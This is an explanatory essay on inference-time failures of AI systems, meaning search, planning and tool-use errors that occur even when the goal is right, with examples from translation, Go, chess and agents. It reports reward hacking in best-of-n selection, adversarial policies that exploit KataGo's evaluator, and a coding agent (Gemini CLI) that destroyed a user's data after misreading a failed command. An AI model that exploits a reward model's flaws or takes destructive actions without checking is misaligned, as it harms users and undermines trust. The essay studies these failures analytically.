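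The dispute matters because the same empty translation can be classed as either a goal error or an inference-time failure. If the system's goal is to output the most probable sentence, the goal is wrong and exact search achieves it. If the goal is to translate well, and the probabilities are the system's beliefs about what a translator might write, then choosing the most probable sentence is a bad decision based on fairly good beliefs, which makes it an inference-time failure. We can't tell from the numbers which description is right. The choice is mostly a matter of convenience for a translation program, but it is more serious for an agent, because behaviour alone doesn't determine how much to attribute to the agent's goal and how much to its planner.

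Search also matters much less in some tasks. Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, studied models trained to produce a given form of a word, such as the genitive plural of the German *Bruder*, in 90 languages. For their main model, the empty output was never the most probable one. Greedy search gave 90.34 percent accuracy and exact search 90.37 percent. Since exact search still got about one answer in ten wrong, almost none of greedy search's errors came from the search.

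### Changing inference and nothing else

Stahlberg and Byrne improved the search without changing the model and looked at the result. In general, one can test for an inference-time failure the same way, by holding the weights, the goal and the available information fixed, improving the search, planning or tool use, and checking whether the outcome gets better as measured by V. If it does, inference caused at least part of the loss.

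A version of this test that needs less computation compares scores without running a new search. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022) describes a speech recogniser that transcribes "I love machine learning" as "I love robots". An engineer checks which sentence the system's scoring function rates higher. If the correct sentence scores higher, the search failed to find it; otherwise, the scoring function is at fault. Repeating the check over many errors shows which part to work on. If 95 percent of the errors come from the scoring function, even a perfect search would remove only about 5 percent of them.

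This comparison can mislead when a third output scores higher than both. Suppose a translation model gives the correct translation a log-probability of −12, the beam-search output −15 and the empty translation −8. The correct translation outscores the beam-search output, so by Ng's check the search is at fault. But a perfect search would return the empty translation. Testing whether a better search would help requires running it. Even then, one improvement to the search may help where another hurts, particularly if the evaluator is noisy and a wider search finds more candidates with mistakenly high scores.

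Ng also applies the check to a helicopter that learns to land with its engine off. When a human pilot's landing is better, the check is whether the reward function rates it higher. If it does, the reward is right about that pair of landings and the learning algorithm needs work. If it doesn't, the reward function needs work. Like Sienicki and Sienicki's inequality, this check separates specification errors from other failures but doesn't distinguish learned-goal errors from inference-time failures.

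The test must also count a change as better inference only if it makes the system better at pursuing the goal it already has. Replacing the coin agent's decision procedure with one that heads straight for the coin would make the agent collect far more coins, but that change would also replace its goal. V is used only to judge the effect of a change that meets this restriction.

A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban passes the test. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small maze, and a single wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) reported that trained networks of one design solved about 5 percent more of the medium-difficulty levels when they got extra computation before their first move. A simpler design did not improve. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues,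 2024) looked at how the extra computation helped. During a thinking step, the network sees the same picture again and its move has no effect. Six thinking steps at the start raised the success rate by 4.7 percent, with the same weights and no new information.

The improvement seems to come from better plans. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe on the network's internal activity, and it predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy. Altering that activity often changed the moves, which suggests the network was using the plan. The plan grew longer and more accurate over the thinking steps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise found that the plan improved in every layer of the network. In levels the network solved only with the extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when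 it didn't have that time.

Those lost levels are good examples of inference-time failure, although Taufeeque and colleagues found little sign that the network compares several complete plans and picks the best. Poor planning can cause a failure even without search in that strict sense. A negative result is also weaker evidence than a positive one. When Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to larger mazes, it failed on long zigzag corridors above a certain size, no matter how many thinking steps it was given. More time didn't help, but a different improvement to its planning might have.

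For agents that use tools, the test would be to rerun the task from the step where things went wrong. In one case from *AgentRx*, a customer-service assistant wrongly believed it could cancel part of a pending order, and it cancelled the whole order instead of just a garden hose. If the shop's policy was already in its context, an investigator could make the assistant reread the policy before it acts. This adds no information and doesn't change the assistant's goal. Since language models may answer differently each time, the investigator would need to compare failure rates over many runs, with and without the rereading.

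### Training produces the planner too

An objection to the whole category comes from the Sokoban network. Training, not a programmer, produced its planning skill, along with everything else in its 1.29 million weights. The network even learned to walk in circles sometimes at the start of a level, which slightly reduces its reward but gives it time to improve its plan. If better training would have given it better plans, its planning failures look like training failures, and the inference loss is only another shortfall of training.

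Part of the answer comes from a theory of rational action under limited computing power. Russell and Subramanian start from the fact that a perfectly rational agent usually can't exist, because working out the best action takes time and the world doesn't wait. They therefore look for the best program instead of the best action. Let M be a machine, L_M the set of programs it can run, and **E** the environments the agent may face. A program is bounded optimal if it has the highest expected value on that machine:

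l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l in L_M

Their example is a personal computer playing chess under tournament rules. A program that searches every line of play to the end would eventually find the right move, but it would lose on time. No program on that machine can play perfectly within the time limit, so even the one with the best expected results will lose games that a perfect player would have saved.

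The definition uses V itself to choose the program, which rules out specification errors and learned-goal errors. It also rules out faulty training, since no other program for that machine would do better on average. Any remaining regret therefore comes from limited computation.

A simpler example from the same work has three decision procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. Russell and Subramanian prove that, with a known deadline, the best program is the single procedure with the highest expected reward among those that finish in time. If the deadline is 6 seconds, the best program is the 5-second procedure. Its expected reward is 0.2 lower than that of the 7-second procedure, and only a faster machine or a later deadline could make up the difference.

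The inference loss therefore has two parts. Let a_B be the option that the best program for the machine would choose:

V(a_G) − V(a_out) = [V(a_G) − V(a_B)] + [V(a_B) − V(a_out)]

The first bracket is the loss due to the machine's limits, and the second is the loss from running a worse program than the best one the machine can run. Both make sense only as averages, since a poor program can do well by luck in a single case. For a neural network with a fixed design and a fixed amount of time, the possible settings of the weights correspond to the programs, and training searches among them.

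Better training can shrink the gap between an agent's program and the bounded-optimal one, but it can't reduce the mistakes that the bounded-optimal program itself makes. Russell and Subramanian show this for agents built from learned decision procedures. If each procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of a procedure's quality is within ε_q of the truth, then with high probability the resulting program loses at most ε + 2ε_q compared with the bounded-optimal one. More training examples bring that bound closer to zero.

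They also define a looser standard, under which a program is "basically along the right lines" if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would match any rival running on the original machine. The Sokoban experiment is similar, since six thinking steps give the same network more computation. But it doesn't show that the network was the best one possible for its size. Some of the levels it failed may have been unsolvable for any network of that design without the extra steps, while better training might have let it solve others.

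Bounded optimality therefore answers only part of the objection. An assistant that has learned to drop the middle of long paths probably hasn't reached the limits of its machine, and better training could remove the habit. Avižienis and colleagues would call the habit a development fault, which an unusually long path activates in use. Training also produces learned-goal errors, but the two kinds differ in what training got wrong. Better planning would make the coin agent pursue its wrong goal more effectively, whereas reading the path a second time before deleting anything would make the assistant more likely to delete the drafts and keep the contracts.

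## How does search fail when the goal is right?

When a system with the right goal searches and still chooses badly, the cause may be the search procedure, the evaluator that scores the options, or the way the two interact. Games are a good place to start because their rules define the goal.

### Stopping too early

A chess program can't follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it looks a limited number of moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function, often based on a count of the pieces. It then works backwards by minimax, which assumes that the program will choose the highest-scoring move on its own turns and the opponent will choose the lowest-scoring one. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, described a weakness of this design and named it the horizon effect.

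Suppose a chess program looks six moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and finds that it will lose its queen on the sixth. Giving up a rook first would delay that loss until the eighth move. The search stops before then, with the queen still on the board, so the program sacrifices the rook and later loses the queen too.

Berliner traced such errors to an interaction between the evaluation function and the rule for ending the search. The piece count is accurate for the position where the search stops but a poor guide to what happens next. A better evaluation function would help by giving a low score to a position in which the queen cannot be saved. A better stopping rule would help by continuing the search while captures or checks are pending, a method called quiescence search, though some consequences will always lie beyond any practical search limit. The lost rook is an inference-time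 failure because the better stopping rule changes neither the goal nor the evaluation function.

### Searching deeper and playing worse

Searching deeper moves the horizon back, but it doesn't help in every game. It worked very well in chess, where hardware that allowed deeper search was a key reason for the success of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997, according to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022). But Nau (1980) proved in *Pathology on Game Trees* that on infinitely many game trees, deeper minimax search makes decisions more and more random, as long as the search doesn't reach the end of the game.

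In these trees every position offers m + n moves. Where the choice matters, m of them are correct and n are wrong, so a player choosing at random would be right with probability m/(m + n). Nau assumed that the evaluator's errors are independent from one position to the next. For almost every such evaluator, and all but finitely many values of m and n, the probability of a correct decision approaches m/(m + n) as the search gets deeper. This happens because all the available moves become increasingly likely to receive the same minimax score, so the program must choose among them at random.

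Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, found the same behaviour in a game that Judea Pearl had invented for another purpose. The board is a grid of randomly placed 1s and 0s. The players take turns cutting it in half and discarding one half, and the last remaining square decides the winner. Nau's evaluator counts the 1s. Fifteen moves from the end, when one of the two available moves wins and the other loses, a program that looks one move ahead chooses correctly 59 percent of the time. When it looks 13 moves ahead, it chooses correctly only 50 percent of the time. When it looks 14 moves ahead, it searches enough of the game to choose correctly every time.

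Nau argued that the evaluator did not cause the failure, because counting 1s becomes much more accurate near the end of the game. The deeper searches used better estimates and still did worse. To look for another cause, Nau changed how the board was filled so that neighbouring positions had similar strength, but kept the moves and the evaluator the same. In simulations of the modified game, 14 moves from the end, accuracy rose from 88 percent at depth 1 to 98 percent at depth 12. In Pearl's game, it fell from 60 to 50 percent over the same range. Strong positions in chess also tend to lead to other strong positions, which may be one reason deeper search helps there.

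Whether deeper minimax search makes play worse depends on the evaluator as well as the game. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, ran a game program with two evaluation functions. One recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, and the other recognised them at various levels. Deeper search made play worse with the first but not with the second. The problem also occurs outside invented games. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found situations where it occurs in two chess endgames, a modified version of kalah, and a sliding-tile puzzle.

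Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that more search can make decisions worse even when the evaluator gives the true value of every position. They studied Monte-Carlo tree search, which builds its tree gradually, spends more effort on promising moves, and scores each move by the average of the evaluations below it. In their artificial games, a setting called the critical rate, γ, determines how unforgiving the game is. The proof covers games with γ = 1, where every move other than the best one loses whenever the choice matters.

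The proof relies on making the program explore very evenly. A perfect evaluator identifies the winning move after a few evaluations. But deeper in the tree, the proportion of winning positions is about the same below a good move as below a bad one. As the search adds more of these positions to each move's average, the difference between the averages disappears.

This is an extreme case. For a tree of N positions, the proof requires an exploration setting of at least √(N³ / (2 log N)). That is about 330 for a tree of 100 positions, although the values the program compares lie between −1 and 1. In experiments with less extreme settings and imperfect evaluators, Nguyen and Ramanujan still found the effect throughout the games with γ = 1, but almost never at γ = 0.5. They estimated that γ was above 0.9 in 40 to 50 percent of the chess positions they sampled, but did not test whether the effect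 occurs in chess.

### Choosing the highest of many noisy estimates

Suppose every option open to a system is truly worth 0, and the system's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the system picks the option with the highest estimate, which usually has a large positive error. The chosen option is still worth 0, but its estimated value averages about 1.5 when there are 10 options, 2.5 when there are 100, and 3.2 when there are 1,000.

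James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. The expected disappointment, which is the average gap between the chosen option's estimated value and its true value, shrinks when the options differ more. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options. If all three are equally good, the expected disappointment is 0.85. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, and the chance of choosing the best option is 73 percent. At three standard deviations apart, the disappointment is 0.07 and the chance of choosing the best option is 98 percent. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation.

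Disappointment, or getting less than expected, is different from regret, or getting less than the best option would have given. When all the options are worth 0, the system expects too much but loses nothing by its choice, so there is no inference loss. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing among treatments tested in experiments, treats overestimating the winner and regret as separate problems and shows that the best correction depends on which one matters to the decision-maker.

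The curse does cause regret when the system compares uncertain options with one it knows well. Suppose we add a safe option that the system knows is worth exactly 1. The estimate for one uncertain option worth 0 will exceed 1 about 16 percent of the time, so the average loss is 0.16. With 10 such options the average loss is 0.82, and with 100 the system almost always chooses wrongly and loses 1. Considering more options makes the decision worse, even though no estimate is biased.

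Smith and Winkler proposed adjusting the estimates by Bayesian methods. In a simple version, the system moves each estimate towards the average for options of that kind. If true values vary around the average with variance τ² and the errors have variance σ², it keeps only a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of each estimate's distance from the average. In the example, the uncertain options all have the same true value, so the fraction is 0 and the system takes the safe option. The system can make this adjustment with the same evaluator, as long as it has a good idea of how noisy the evaluator is and how much the true values of options usually differ. If it has that information and doesn't use it, the fault lies in how it chooses.

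If all the estimates are equally noisy and the options come from the same population, the correction doesn't change their ranking, so a system that has to pick one will pick the same one. This matters for a recent attempt to explain why language models sometimes do worse with more search. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) studies beam search over whole steps of reasoning, in which the system generates k continuations of each of the k partial solutions it has kept and scores all n = k² candidates.

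In their model, one candidate is right and the others are wrong. The right one is better by Δ, and every score has noise of standard deviation σ. The highest score among the wrong candidates exceeds their true quality by roughly σ√(2 log(n − 1)). Setting this equal to Δ gives a maximum useful number of candidates:

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

A modest improvement in the evaluator therefore allows a much wider search. The limit is fewer than 3 candidates when Δ is at most σ, and about 16 when Δ = 2.33σ.

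Dalal and colleagues tested beam search on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 5,975 questions and beams up to four wide. When the search scored candidates by the model's own confidence in its text, the widest beam lowered accuracy by 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral, and did not change it for Qwen. When a separate model trained to judge reasoning steps scored the candidates, the widest beam raised accuracy by 6.2 points for Llama, 8.9 for Mistral and 3.4 for Qwen.

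The comparison shows that the evaluator makes a large difference, but the formula doesn't fully explain the declines. If the scores are equally noisy, the right candidate still has a better chance of coming first than any single wrong one. Picking the highest score would then help less and less as n grew, but it would never be worse than picking at random. A real decline requires an evaluator whose errors favour wrong answers, for example by rewarding fluent text. The declines are also uncertain, since the standard error for Llama at the widest beam was 3.4 points.

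### Pushing a learned evaluator too far

Best-of-n sampling is one of the simplest kinds of search. A language model writes n answers to the same question, a reward model (a network trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer) scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

One can calculate how far this moves the system from its ordinary behaviour. Rank all possible answers by their score and let u be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 to 1. A single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere. The best of n samples has probability density nu^(n−1), as Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, note. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, is then:

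KL = ∫₀¹ nu^(n−1) log(nu^(n−1)) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is exact if no two answers have the same score, and an upper bound otherwise. It grows slowly, from 1.4 at n = 10 to 5.9 at n = 1,000. But the best of 1,000 answers is on average in the top 0.1 percent of the ranking, and the reward model's training data may have included very few answers like that.

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one reward model as the "gold" standard in place of human judgement and trained other reward models to imitate its preferences. When they selected answers with one of the imitations, quality as measured by the gold model rose at first, then fell as the optimisation continued. Researchers now call this effect inference-time reward hacking when it comes from selecting outputs rather than from training.

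Yu, Wu and Block (2026) give an example in *From Curiosity to Caution*, using tasks with definite right answers. They had a small Llama model write up to 512 answers to each question and used a reward model to select among them. They also tried a method they call caution, which trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unusual, so the method lowers its score. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly at the best number of samples and at 512.

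| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BBH-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On BBH-Hard, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 512 was almost never correct. "Caution alone" ignores the reward model's score and picks the most typical answer. On the two harder tests, it did better than both methods that used the score, and the highest scores were evidence that an answer was wrong.

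A reward model can be useful on ordinary answers and still fail at the top of its range. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain this by comparing the scores of right and wrong answers. Suppose both follow bell curves, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest score among the right answers beats the highest among the wrong ones. With few samples, the means matter most. With many samples, the curve with the wider spread produces the highest score. Accuracy therefore rises and then falls if right answers score better on average (μ_c > μ_w) but wrong answers vary more (σ_w > σ_c). The wrong answers start to catch up at roughly:

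n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²)

Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, n* is about 7. If it is 1.25, n* is about 3,000. The safe amount of search therefore depends heavily on how the evaluator behaves at the extremes, where developers have the least data. If the two standard deviations are equal, accuracy keeps rising towards 100 percent with more search, so noise alone does not cause the fall in accuracy.

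A single overall measure of the reward model's quality would not show that output quality can rise and then fall as more samples are drawn. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) derives a formula in which expected quality changes in proportion to ρ√(ln N), where N is the number of samples and ρ is the correlation between the learned reward and the user's true preference. Under this formula, more sampling always helps, always hurts or does nothing, depending on the sign of ρ. The formula assumes a linear relation between the learned reward and the true preference. For quality to rise and then fall, that relation has to change somewhere near the top of the learned reward's range.

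Khalaf and colleagues define the hacking threshold as the point beyond which more optimisation lowers the true reward while the learned reward keeps rising. They state a theorem that, for best-of-n with any bounded true reward, the curve of true reward against n has at most one turning point. That seems too strong. Suppose the only good answers are those between the 50th and 60th percentiles of the reward model's ranking and those in the top 0.1 percent. The chance of returning a good answer is then 0.6ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ. It rises from 10.1 percent at n = 1 to 11.2 percent at n = 2, falls to 1.5 percent at n = 10, and reaches 63 percent at n = 1,000. The curve does have at most one turning point if true quality changes direction no more than once as the score rises, which is probably closer to most real cases.

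A system can also hedge by not always taking the top answer. Khalaf and colleagues choose among the n answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen. In one experiment, they made the reward model wrong only about the top 5 percent of 60,000 answers. With about 50 or more samples, the best amount of hedging gave a true reward about 10 percent higher than ordinary best-of-n. Finding that amount requires some answers with known true scores. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) also proves that best-of-n can fail to reach the lowest achievable regret, and that a method that accounts for the reward model's uncertainty can reach it.

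These results make the failure look like bad inference, because a different selection rule does better with the same reward model. On GSM8K, taking fewer samples would have recovered almost eight points. But, as with the empty translations, the classification depends on whether the score is the system's goal or only evidence of a correct answer. If the score is the goal, taking 512 samples achieves it better, and the failure is a specification error. Khalaf and colleagues also list "goal misgeneralization" among the names for reward hacking. Treating the score as evidence seems more natural, since developers usually add a reward model to find good answers, but the reward model still scored the answers wrongly.

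### Go programs that lose to strange opponents

In the board game Go, players place stones on a grid to surround territory, and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, combines Monte-Carlo tree search with a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs specifically to beat KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). These programs won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

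These opponents win by getting KataGo to make serious blunders, not by playing Go well. In the best-known version of the attack, KataGo builds a large ring of connected stones, the opponent slowly surrounds it, and KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

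KataGo fails in these games because it wrongly estimates the value of the position. Nothing suggests that it has any goal other than winning, and losing a large group of stones serves no rival goal. It isn't missing information either, because the whole board is visible.

More search doesn't reliably correct that estimate. The search that makes KataGo superhuman against ordinary opponents did not protect it from this one. Unlimited search would correct the estimate because it would reach finished games, which the rules score exactly. But a practical search stops much earlier and relies on the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network makes the same mistake in most of those positions, averaging more of its estimates will repeat the mistake. The network also influences which moves are searched, so the search can miss the ones that would reveal the danger.

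Retraining has helped only partly. Wang and colleagues found that versions of KataGo trained against the attack still had the underlying weakness. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents could still beat every defended program.

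### Is the search or the evaluator at fault?

One way to separate evaluator errors from search errors is to imagine replacing only the evaluator with a perfect one, and then changing only the search.

| Failure | Would a perfect evaluator prevent it? | Could a change to the search prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon effect | Yes | Often, by searching until the position settles |
| Deeper minimax playing worse | Yes | Sometimes, by looking less far ahead |
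| Monte-Carlo averaging | No | Yes, by exploring less evenly |
| Optimizer's curse | Yes | Yes, if the system knows how noisy its estimates are |
| Best-of-n over-optimization | Yes | Partly, by sampling less or hedging |
| KataGo's blunders | Yes | Only with far more search than is practical |

Only the Monte-Carlo result is a failure of search in the strictest sense, because it persists with a perfect evaluator. Almost no real evaluator is perfect, so a more practical standard is whether the search makes sound use of the evaluator it has. By that standard, the horizon effect and the optimizer's curse are also pure inference failures. The piece count is accurate in the first and the noisy estimates are right on average in the second, but in both cases the system draws the wrong conclusion. Minimax pathology is usually a pure inference failure too, though Abramson's experiment shows that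 the evaluator can contribute to it.

Best-of-n over-optimization and KataGo's blunders both result mainly from evaluator flaws. In best-of-n, the system's own search finds the flaw, so the danger grows with the computation it uses, even without an adversary. KataGo's opponent found the flaw through its own training and could still exploit it if KataGo's search were limited.

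## How do planning and tool use fail when the goal is right?

An agent that manages files or servers often sees only part of its situation and has to read the results of its actions to learn what they did. A Go program, by contrast, sees the whole board and knows exactly what each move will do. The agent reads the current state, plans, calls a tool, reads the result and revises the plan, then repeats. Even with the right goal, it can go wrong at any of these steps, and a mistake in one pass can spoil the next.

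### One pass through the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to free space on a server by copying last year's log files to an archive drive, then deleting the originals. The user adds that the March logs must stay where they are because of an audit.

| Step | What can break | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read the state | False belief | The agent assumes that the archive drive has enough room, but it doesn't |
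| Plan | Bad decomposition | The agent plans to delete each original immediately, leaving no step for checking the copies |
| Call a tool | Wrong tool or argument | It types a file pattern that also matches this year's logs |
| Read the result | Misread result | Copying stops after 300 of 500 files, and the agent takes the message for success |
| Revise the plan | Lost instruction | After many more messages, the request about the March logs is no longer in its context |
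| Act irreversibly | No check | It deletes the originals without comparing them with the copies |

The missing check in the last row lets an earlier error do permanent harm. The agent would still have forgotten about the March logs, but it would have noticed the incomplete copy if it had compared the two folders before deleting anything.

A tool call can also fail before the tool runs, if the model's output isn't in the fixed format the scaffold needs. *MASLab* (2025), which compares systems of several language-model agents, examined the errors of one such system running on a 14-billion-parameter model. In one step, the model had to list a set number of agents in a particular format. Formatting problems that left the system with no final answer made up 53 percent of its incorrect outputs on a test of broad knowledge and 57 percent on a mathematics test. Those failures don't show that the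 model was unable to solve the problems.

An incident from July 2025 shows how an error in one step can carry into the next. According to the AI Incident Database, a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, asked Google's coding agent Gemini CLI to rename a directory and move its contents into a new subdirectory. The agent couldn't rename the directory it was working in, so it sensibly proposed creating the new directory first and then moving the files. But the command to create the directory failed, and the agent continued as if it had worked. Its file operations then destroyed Gupta's data, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data*.

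Here the agent misread a result in one pass and so began the next with a false belief about the state. The failure could go under either heading, or under "no check", because listing the new directory before moving anything would have exposed the problem.

### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a task takes 100 steps that must all succeed. If each step independently has a 99 percent chance of success, the chance that they all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per step, it is about 90 percent.

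Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same reasoning to estimate how long a task a model can complete. If p is the chance of success at each step, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is roughly:

H_s = ln(s) / ln(p)

For an even chance of success (s = 0.5), the longest task a model can attempt is about 69 steps at 99 percent reliability per step and 693 steps at 99.9 percent. When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles this limit. An improvement that barely changes scores on short tests can therefore make a large difference on long tasks.

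The formula assumes that reliability is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the system never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues use these assumptions only for illustration. Real agents depart from them in several ways, some of which improve their chances of success.

Errors may cluster in particular runs. Suppose half of all runs are easy and the agent makes no errors in them, while in the harder half each step succeeds 98 percent of the time. Average reliability per step is still 99 percent, and 100-step runs still contain one error on average. But about 57 percent of runs now finish without an error, because all the errors occur in the harder half.

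Agents can also repair mistakes. If an agent with 99 percent reliability per step notices and undoes nine out of ten of its errors, its effective reliability rises to 99.9 percent, and its chance of finishing 100 steps successfully rises from 37 to 90 percent. This only works for errors the agent can undo, so a run with hundreds of small, reversible edits may be safer than one with a single command that deletes a database.

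Long tasks can also be harder than the formula predicts, because reliability may fall as a run goes on and one mistake may cause several more. For example, an agent that is wrong about which folder it is in may get every later command wrong.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

When an agent fails at a long task, it is often hard to tell whether it made a bad plan, lacked some knowledge, or carried out a good plan badly. Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate failures of execution. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, and added it to a running total. The words served as the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge, so the model had nothing to decide, and almost any error it made would be what Reason calls a slip or lapse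 rather than a mistake.

They tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and instructed them to answer without reasoning first. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make an error within 15 turns. A model that got each turn right 99 percent of the time would have had a better than even chance of completing 68 turns without an error.

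Larger models lasted for many more turns than smaller ones. Greater knowledge can't explain this, because the dictionary contained everything the models needed and most of them could already do a single turn almost perfectly. The difficulty seems to have been keeping track of the total. When models only had to look up numbers, or only had to add two numbers, they stayed nearly perfect over long runs. When they received the numbers directly but had to maintain a running total, accuracy declined slowly, and it declined faster when they also had to look up the numbers.

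Accuracy on individual turns also fell during a run. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline was not simply the first error carried forward. Two possible causes were the growing length of the context and the presence of the model's own mistakes in it.

To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even when the history was entirely correct, so length mattered. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. In models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, the effect of length almost disappeared over 100 turns, but self-conditioning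 did not.

Self-conditioning can't cause the first error in a run, since it needs an error to start from. But after an agent has made one mistake, self-conditioning makes another more likely, just when the agent needs to notice the problem and repair it.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models learn to produce likely continuations of their context, and a history full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes. As with the empty translations, the model's goal could be either to continue the text plausibly or to add correctly. Another result favours the second. When the researchers hid all but the most recent turns from Gemma3-12B, it stayed accurate for longer with the same weights. Each turn depends only on the latest total and the dictionary, so the model didn't need the older turns.

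Explicit reasoning helped much more than size did. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering stayed just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Prompting other models to write out their steps didn't remove the effect. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to complete the task instead of continuing the text, and the scaffold removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so they approached each turn afresh. Their reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers.

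Reasoning also let models carry out more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once without it. GPT-5, using reasoning, could add 2,176 numbers and be right at least 80 percent of the time, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results date from September 2025, and newer models have since replaced all three. Taking a majority vote among many answers given without reasoning helped only slightly, even when they used as much generated text as reasoning did. Longer reasoning can also have drawbacks, including less consistent behaviour from one run to the next.

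Asking models at each turn to verify the previous total and recalculate it if necessary gave mixed results. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checking filled up their context, and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

Adding numbers from a dictionary is much simpler than running a server, where an agent has many possible actions and several plans may work. To look for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs from three benchmarks. They estimated that the failures resembled self-conditioning in about 20 percent of cases on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33 percent on WebShop, an online shopping task, and 48 percent on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks in text. In one WebShop run, the agent kept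 rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. But an agent might repeat an error because a false belief persists, not because earlier errors in its context make new ones more likely. Researchers could distinguish these causes in the main experiment because they rewrote the agent's history, but they usually can't do so from notes on a finished run.

### What agent logs show

Researchers have also tried to classify failures directly from traces, the logs of what agents wrote and did. The best-known taxonomy, MAST, covers systems in which several language-model agents divide up a task. Cemri, Pan and colleagues developed it with six expert annotators in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). By October 2025, it drew on 1,642 traces from seven software frameworks and had 14 types of failure in three groups. Human annotators agreed with one another at 0.88, on a scale where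 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. A language model used as a judge reached 0.77.

An early version, built from a little over 200 traces, put 41.8 percent of failures under "specification issues", 36.9 percent under "inter-agent misalignment" and 21.3 percent under "task verification", as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports. The first two terms have different meanings here than in the standard division in alignment, so these figures don't show that nearly 80 percent of the failures were specification errors or wrong goals.

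In MAST, the specification is the description of the task and of each agent's role. The first group includes unclear descriptions, but also agents that disobey a clear one, repeat finished steps, or lose part of the conversation. This last failure is close to the lost instruction in the table above, and it can happen even when the developers asked for exactly the right thing. The group's later name, "system design issues", is less likely to cause confusion. "Inter-agent misalignment" covers agents that fail to work together, for example because one ignores information from another, and agents whose actions don't match their own reasoning. Neither failure requires a goal that conflicts with what people want.

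Many of the failures in all three groups could therefore be inference-time failures, but we can't determine how many from the percentages. High agreement between annotators shows that they apply the labels in the same way, but the labelled error may not have caused the failure, and the system might have failed without it.

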